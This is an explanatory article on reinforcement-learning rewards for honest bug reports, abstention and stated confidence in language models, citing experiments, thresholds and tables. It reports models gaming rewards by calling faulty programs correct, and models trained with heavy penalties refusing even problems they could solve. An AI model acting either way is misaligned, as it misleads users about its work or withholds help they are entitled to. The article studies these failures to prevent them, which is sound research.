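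$$p\,r > b$$

A 3-billion-parameter coding model had a success rate of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With $b = 0.3$, the model should therefore remain honest if $r$ is above 0.41. The table shows one run at each of four values of $r$.

| $r$ | $pr/b$ | Faulty programs called buggy, step 10 | Step 30 | Step 100 | Correct programs called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
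| 0.510 | 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 51% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 45% |

Before training, the model correctly identified 66% of the faulty programs and 80% of the correct ones. After training at a ratio of 0.95, it labeled every program as correct, as the condition predicts.

At 1.25, honesty fell to zero before recovering. Half the training programs were correct, and learning to call them correct made the model more likely to call faulty ones correct too. This effect fades once the model consistently calls the correct programs correct. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained on faulty programs alone, the dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. A developer who stopped the run at 1.25 after 30 steps would have wrongly concluded that the reward had failed.

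At a ratio of 3, the model had the opposite problem and called more than half of the correct programs buggy, because the reward for finding bugs was too high. From measurements made before training, Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated that the ratio could rise to about 2.2 before this problem appeared. A second code model also stayed accurate on correct programs at a ratio of 2 but not at 3.

The success rate can also improve during training, so some runs can recover from just below the threshold. On logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs that rewarded only valid attempts. Four control runs rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward, and honesty collapsed in all of them. The validity check helped because it rewarded improvement at the task.

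This suggests rewarding checked attempts generously at first, then cutting the reward once the model's new success rate satisfies the condition. On harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only valid attempts, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then cut the reward to a level where the ratio was 0.92 at the old success rate and 1.07 at the new one. Three runs on this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start. They tested the schedule only on logic puzzles.

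### When "I don't know" pays too much

In their abstention test, "I don't know" is the unchecked response and an answer is the checked attempt, so the danger is that the model will claim not to know things it does know. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K school maths problems, scoring a right answer $1$, a wrong answer $-\lambda$ and "I don't know" $0$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three scores leaves the advantages unchanged and gives the earlier form of the reward, with $r = 1 + \lambda$ and $b = \lambda$. The condition becomes $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same threshold as in the penalty formula of Kalai and colleagues.

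The model got 70.1% of the problems right when it answered, so the critical penalty is 2.34. Before training, it declined to answer 2% of the test problems.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed | Declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model's accuracy rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, so it kept answering. At 9.38, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering altogether, declining even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

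So a penalty that works in a test can make a model stop answering when it is used in training. The formula's penalty for 90% confidence is 9, close to the value that had this effect on this model. The formula assumes that a model judges each question separately. In training, what the model learns from one problem affects its behaviour on others, so a model that often refuses hard problems can start refusing easy ones too. Once every sampled response to a problem is "I don't know", the rewards in that group are all equal, and training on that problem no longer pushes the model to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and calls it a caveat to the proposal of Kalai and colleagues.

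A moderate penalty did not make this model very selective either. With a penalty of 2.93, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. Wei and colleagues got more selective refusals, perhaps because a model can detect an unfamiliar fact more easily than a sum it will get wrong.

A developer who wants a high threshold could start with a low penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. This would apply the schedule to abstention, though the evidence for it is indirect. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a method called KARL, whose developers found that a fixed three-level reward locked in too many early refusals. KARL's developers therefore moved abstention training to a later stage. Bottman and Oblomkov also warn that their condition applies to GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO has a different threshold, so developers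 who use it need to test the penalty in a short trial run.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid paying for refusals at all. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64.

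A model gets the highest average reward when it states its true probability $p$ of being right. If $p$ is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives only 0.20. The average reward for honest confidence is $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Not every confidence score has this second property. With a logarithmic score, a model with an even chance of being right would average −0.19 at best, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

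Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed the necessary paragraphs from some of the HotpotQA questions.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
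| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Maths | RLCR after SFT | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. It would have had the same error if it had reported complete certainty every time. Training still reduced its error on HotpotQA, because it was right more often, but increased it on other subjects. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

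A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence is useful. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 0.62 would have no calibration error, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone pick out the doubtful answers. A better test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR scored 0.69, and the model rewarded only for correct answers scored 0.50.

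Much of the gain is possible without changing the answering model. Damani and colleagues took the model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards and trained a separate classifier to predict whether its answers were correct. This reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.07. But the classifier was as large as the answering model, so this method requires training and running two models. RLCR's main overhead is longer output, 249 tokens per answer instead of 92, because the model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, RLCR used 113 tokens per answer and had a calibration error of 0.09.

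RLCR doesn't teach a model to decline, so the developer has to add a rule, such as showing "I don't know" whenever the stated confidence is below 0.75. A medical service and a quiz game can therefore use the same model with different cutoffs, whereas a three-level reward fixes one cutoff during training. RLCR also requires the model to answer every time, so it can't learn to refuse every question. No experiment here compares RLCR with the three-level reward on the same model and questions.

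### Detecting over-refusal

The share of wrong answers doesn't show over-refusal, since a model that declines everything gives no wrong answers. Wei and colleagues compared their method with others, including R-Tuning, which uses SFT to teach a model to write "I don't know" for factual questions that it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, the R-Tuning model answered only 6.4% of the problems wrong, the lowest rate of any method in the comparison. But it declined 91.3% and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model.

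The simplest check is to ask the model answerable questions several times each before training and keep those it gets right every time. If the model refuses any of these questions after training, the refusal is probably unnecessary. This check revealed the collapse on school maths at a penalty of 9.38.

To check whether the trained model is right to decline harder questions, the developer can ask for its best guess on each one it declined. With a threshold of 75%, the model declines too often if 85% of these guesses are right, but its refusals are sound if only 20% are. The same check would help interpret the R-Tuning result. Ordinary SFT on the same factual questions reduced GSM8K accuracy to 16.3%, so R-Tuning may have damaged the model's maths as well as its willingness to try.

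During training, it helps to track the share of groups in which every sample declines to answer. If that share rises on problems the model used to solve, that is a reason to stop training and lower the penalty before the model quits answering.

### Whether the gains carry over

Shi and colleagues used only maths questions to train their models to decline, yet Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 99% of the unanswerable factual questions in SelfAware. They take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the test included no answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The model still got 85% of GSM8K problems right, so it doesn't decline every maths question, but it might decline every factual one. Every training question also ended with an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't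 know the answer, so a developer should repeat the tests without that instruction.

The evidence for TruthRL is better because it includes right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Training on factual questions with the three-level reward did not make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overly cautious in math, which it was already good at. It declined only 2.7% of GSM8K problems, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

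Calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error there compared with the right-or-wrong reward, but the remaining error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. On unfamiliar subjects, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Adding a short round of SFT before RLCR reduced the error further, to 0.18, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. A confidence limit chosen on one subject may therefore let through too many wrong answers on another, so the developer should set it separately for each kind of question users will ask.
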